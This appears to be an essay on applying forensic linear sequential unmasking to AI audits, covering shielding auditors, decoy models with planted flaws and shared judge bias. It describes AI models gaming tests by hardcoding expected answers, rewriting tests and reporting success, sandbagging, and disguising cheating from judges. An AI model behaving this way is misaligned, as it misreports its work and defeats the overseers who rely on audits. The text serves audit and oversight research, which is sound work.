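Applying linear sequential unmasking (LSU) to an AI audit requires a counterpart for each thing a fingerprint examiner handles. The trace corresponds to the record of what the model did, which includes transcripts of its conversations and actions, and its test results. The reference sample corresponds to the developer's description of the model, and a colleague's conclusion corresponds to an earlier audit.

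A fingerprint examiner can't do the job without the exemplar, but an auditor can judge whether a model cheated on a task without knowing what the developer thinks of the model. By Thompson's test of relevance, the developer's opinion is irrelevant to that judgment, because it doesn't affect how the transcript would look if the model had cheated, or if it hadn't. Which files the model had permission to change is highly relevant. Shielding the auditor is difficult because the same report may include both the developer's opinion and the file permissions.

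### What evaluators already hide

Some researchers already withhold information from the people who grade AI systems. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems that interview psychiatric patients. The human evaluators did not know the hypothesis, which system had produced a transcript, or which system the researchers expected to do better. The researchers also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, because they might have their own expectations. Evaluators did receive the clinical answer key for each case, because they needed it for grading.

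When AI systems do the grading, researchers can edit what the graders see. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removed each model's characteristic formatting and style where possible, labelled the answers anonymously, and stored the key to the labels separately. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used AI raters that were not told which model had produced each output, and kept the scores in a log that researchers could add to but not alter. The raters then scored the same responses again without some of the reference information, to check whether it had influenced their scores.

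AI research also has an example of blind verification. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined how 114 studies of self-improving AI systems supported their claims. An AI assistant proposed answers to a list of questions about each study, and a person then answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two differed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader settled each difference without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the person 174 times. A person who had started from the assistant's answers would probably have missed many of those errors.

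The term "double-blind" can be misleading here. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the outside evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google DeepMind could not see their test questions or the responses. This protects the developer's property and prevents the developer from training a model on the test, but it does not shield the evaluators from their own expectations, since they still knew whose model they were testing.

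*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for outside audits. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends that the most advanced developers soon reach the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors would set their own criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not steer the conclusions. These safeguards are valuable, but they mostly protect independence and access. An independent auditor with full access could still read the risk report first and repeat its mistakes, as Kenneth Moses repeated the FBI's mistake despite being independent of it.

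### A possible sequence

The sequence below is extrapolated from LSU. Brundage and colleagues do not propose it, and none of the evaluations above used the full sequence.

1. A case manager reads everything and writes down the question for the auditors. The case manager then removes the developer's conclusions, any earlier audit, the release plans and, where possible, the model's name from the files.
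2. The auditors study the model's behaviour alone, through transcripts, test results and experiments of their own. They record each finding and how confident they are in it.
3. They receive technical documents, such as a description of the tools and permissions the model had.
4. They receive information about training, such as which behaviour the developer rewarded.
5. They receive the developer's risk report and any earlier audit.
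6. At every step, they log each change to their findings and the reason for it. If they want to reverse a confident finding, a colleague who has not seen the new material reviews it first.

The order follows the LSU-E criteria, with the most objective and least suggestive material first. The table shows how much of the procedure already exists.

| Forensic practice | Counterpart in an AI audit | Status |
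|---|---|---|
| Masking the source | Removing the model's name and style | In use in some research |
| Case manager | One person holds the full file | Separate label keys are in use; the wider role is an extrapolation |
| Trace before reference sample | Behaviour before the developer's account | Extrapolation |
| Logged changes | A record that nobody can alter later | In use for scores; reviewing reversals is an extrapolation |
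| Blind verification | A second auditor who has not seen the first conclusion | In use in some research |
| Decoys | Models with planted flaws, and clean models | In use in research exercises; adding them to a real audit is an extrapolation |
| Keeping outsiders from steering the result | Developers correct facts but not conclusions | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |

A case manager who hides too much will make the audit worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested LLM judges with and without the material that an answer had to be consistent with. In one example, an assistant said that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer sounded careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the sources, it noticed that one of them gave a price range. On a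 larger set of claims, three judges scored 57 to 59 per cent without the source and 78 to 80 per cent with it, while guessing would score 50 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know a model's instructions is in much the same position as the judge without the sources.

The auditor may not need the whole file. In another of their tests, a judge found 98 per cent as many errors with the most relevant 11 per cent of the source as with all of it. A case manager could therefore pass on short extracts, although choosing them gives the case manager some influence over the result. Kumar and colleagues also found that giving a judge the news article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but that adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of that improvement. This is a reason to be wary of giving auditors the developer's summary along with the raw evidence,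 although a finding about news summaries may not hold for risk reports.

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for withholding earlier audits. It asked AI models factual questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a statement about which answer most people chose. The model Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5 per cent correctly alone, but only 40 per cent after reading the reasoning and answer of another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Copying can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen's answers were right about 80 per cent of the time across the four kinds of cue. A model that does well alone may therefore still be bad at checking another's work. Some auditors are much more vulnerable than others, since GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent in the same role.

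### An auditor asked whether a model cheats

Suppose a developer states in a risk report that its new coding model cheats on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing it, for instance by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect without computing them. The numbers in this example are invented.

The case manager gives the auditors 400 transcripts under a code name, with the instructions for each task, the tests, and a list of the files the model could change. The auditors mark 12 transcripts as clear cheating and 20 as doubtful. In one doubtful transcript, the model rewrote a failing test and then reported success.

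According to the technical documents, the tests were faulty in eight of the doubtful cases, and the project's rules allowed the model to repair them. The auditors clear those eight and log why. They then learn from the training information that the developer had penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. This makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model did not cheat, so the auditors return to the transcripts they had cleared because of it and find three more cases of cheating, bringing the total to 15 clear cases, or 3.75 per cent.

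Finally, the auditors read the risk report, which describes such incidents as misunderstandings of the task. They find this explanation persuasive and want to reclassify nine of the 15, which would lower the rate to 1.5 per cent. Because they had been confident in their original classifications of these nine, a colleague who has not read the risk report reviews them.

The developer may be right about some of the nine. But the earlier changes followed from new facts about the tests and the training, while these nine followed from the developer's interpretation, and all nine favoured the developer. If the auditors publish both rates, a regulator who has also read the risk report can avoid counting the developer's opinion twice. An auditor who started with the risk report might have called all nine misunderstandings from the beginning, and nobody would have known there was another way to read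 them.

If the auditor is an AI system, it can also judge the same transcripts twice, once with the risk report and once without. Comparing the two sets of judgments would be an easy way to find out whether that auditor needs shielding. Guerra and colleagues, who used such paired judgments in their experiment, recommend that evaluators always report what each judge saw.

### Decoys with planted behaviours

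In an AI audit, a decoy would be a whole model instead of a pair of prints. Researchers would train some decoys to have a particular flaw, leave others clean, and give them all to the auditors together with the real model. They could then measure how often auditors miss the problem in a flawed decoy and how often they raise a false alarm about a clean one. Mixing both kinds would also keep auditors from assuming there is a flaw to find.

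*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded exercise of this kind, led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. The team also gave some of the five harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team investigated for 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three clean ones. In another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it reversed three verdicts, two of them correctly, and ended with two of the five right.

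If the test had included only the two sandbagging models, the first result would have been one out of two, which doesn't sound terrible. The results on the clean models showed that the team was suspicious of almost everything. A referee enforced the rules, including the barriers between the teams, and investigators had to disclose any accidental exposure to hidden information. A real audit could adopt both the referee and the disclosure rule with little change.

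Larger collections of decoys now exist, but they lack clean models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is close to the cheating example. Given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that merely satisfies the test cases and presents it as a complete solution. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. The agent was instructed to identify the planted behaviour, so it knew there was one.

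Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, gave their auditing agent more neutral instructions. They told it that a medical model "may or may not be biased" and required a verdict of biased, clean or inconclusive. But all 163 models in the audit had a planted bias involving a patient's gender, age or race. An agent that answered "biased" every time would never have been wrong, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. Adding clean models would fix this. Some of them should have harmless trained-in habits, as in the sandbagging exercise, because otherwise an auditor could pass by noticing which models someone had altered.

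An auditor would need a fair number of clean decoys. If the false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms on *n* clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table gives the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. If the auditor raises no false alarms, higher rates are implausible.

| Clean decoys, none flagged | Upper limit on the true false-alarm rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
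| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The difference between the first two rows greatly affects how strong a flag is as evidence. Suppose an auditor flags 58 per cent of flawed models. If it also flags 10 per cent of clean ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 5.8. If it flags 26 per cent of clean ones, the ratio is only 2.2, and a flag is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

Human auditors would need nearly 1,000 hours to examine 30 clean decoys at the rate of the sandbagging exercise, whose first phase took 32 person-hours per model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answers. AI agents can, and AuditBench ran its agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. But running an agent repeatedly on the same ten models doesn't replace testing more models, because an agent fooled once by an odd habit will probably be fooled by it again.

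Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly to misbehave may leave traces that make the flaw easier to find than one that emerged by itself. Such training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace show a damaged model that repeats itself in ordinary conversation, which could reveal to an auditor that it is a decoy. They recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on examples to imitate, and then blending the result with the original model. For one model with an age bias, a blend of one part original to four parts trained kept the bias at full strength and was otherwise more like the original.

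This makes decoys more convincing, but researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so an auditor will probably find a smaller share of real flaws than of planted ones. False alarms are also hard to count, because a supposedly clean model may have natural flaws that nobody knew about. Someone has to check whether the auditor was right before counting a flag on a clean decoy as a mistake.

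### Bias that the auditor shares with the developer

Hiding the developer's opinion can't help if the auditor would make the same mistakes without it. Developers often use an LLM judge to decide which changes to a model to keep. Some of those changes only exploit the judge's mistakes, so over many rounds the judge's scores can rise faster than the model improves.

Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when the auditor's grader has some of the same bias. Let λ (lambda) be the fraction of the development judge's bias that the audit grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the auditor uses the same judge in the same way. Provided the grader's other errors average out to zero, the expected error is

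audited gain − true gain = λ × growth in the development judge's bias.

Suppose a developer trains its model to cheat less, and its judge measures a fall in cheating of 10 percentage points. The true fall is 4 points, and the judge now misses cheating in another 6 per cent of tasks because the model has become better at disguising it. If λ is 0.5, the audit will be wrong by 0.5 × 6 = 3 points and will show a fall of 7 points. The audit would appear to confirm most of the claimed improvement, although more than half of it is false.

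This happens even if the auditor has never heard of the developer or its claim. A case manager can't prevent the error by removing information from the files, because it comes from what the grader fails to notice. New tasks don't solve the problem either if the grader still misses the same tricks.

An auditor could sensibly choose a grader from another company's family of models, since the UK AI Security Institute notes that LLM judges tend to give higher marks to models from their own family. This may not be enough. Chen and colleagues stress that a model's family doesn't determine λ, and cite a judge that learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other families also accepted. In the *Chain-of-Models* experiment, a checker from the same family corrected fewer errors than GPT-4o did on three of the four kinds of bias, but this involved only one same-family pair. By the researchers'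 measure, GPT-4o behaved about as much like Qwen as models from the same family behave like each other. Kimi was the least similar to the other models, yet it checked Qwen's work badly on two kinds of bias.

The auditor therefore has to measure λ, using a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts, or a fixed set of labelled examples. For cheating on programming tasks, the auditor could run the model's code on tests the model has never seen. Code that just returns the answers expected by the known tests will fail the new ones, even if it convinces both judges. Checking whether a model has unwanted aims is much harder, because no program can test for them directly.

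### Leads from the developer

Unlike a fingerprint examiner, who has two prints to compare, an auditor has to decide where to look among an enormous number of possible conversations, as well as judge what they find there. The developer knows where the model has misbehaved before, and hiding this from the auditor could waste most of their time.

AuditBench provides some evidence for and against shielding. In one condition, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations that another auditing program had picked out as the most worrying. With the summaries, the number of investigations in which it detected that a model agreed with users even when they were wrong rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but the number in which it detected an excessive concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the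 model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

These leads came from a general-purpose program. A developer's leads about its own model would often be better, but an auditor who follows them will tend to find what the developer already knows.

An audit could use two teams, one that gets the developer's leads at the start and one that searches without them. Reviewers who don't know which team found what would then judge all the findings, mixed with ordinary transcripts. This arrangement is also an extrapolation, and it costs roughly twice as much as a single search.

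The overlap between the teams' findings would help estimate how many problems both teams missed. Suppose the informed team finds 12 problems and the uninformed team finds 10, including six of the same ones. The uninformed team has then found half of the problems the informed team found. If it has also found half of all problems, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious problems first.

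### What auditors can guess and developers can withhold

A model's identity is hard to hide. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026), AI reviewers compared reasoning from different versions of a system with the names masked, but according to the instructions, the prose could sometimes reveal the version. A professional auditor may recognise a well-known model within minutes. A case manager could have the transcripts rewritten in a neutral style, but this might remove the evasive phrasing that an auditor ought to notice.

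If an auditor recognises the model, it still helps to withhold what this version's risk report claims and what an earlier audit found. Auditors could also guess the model's identity at the end of the audit and say when they first suspected it. How often they guess correctly would show whether the masking worked or whether readers should allow for the company's reputation having influenced the findings.

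The developer's control over the evidence is a more serious problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A developer that hands over only its best transcripts can bias an audit without influencing how the auditor reads them. Shielding could make this worse, because an auditor who knows little about the model may not notice what is missing.

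The case manager should therefore work for the auditors, not the developer, and should draw a random sample from the complete logs instead of accepting logs the developer has selected. The auditors should also run their own tests and list in their report anything they requested but did not receive. All of this requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.
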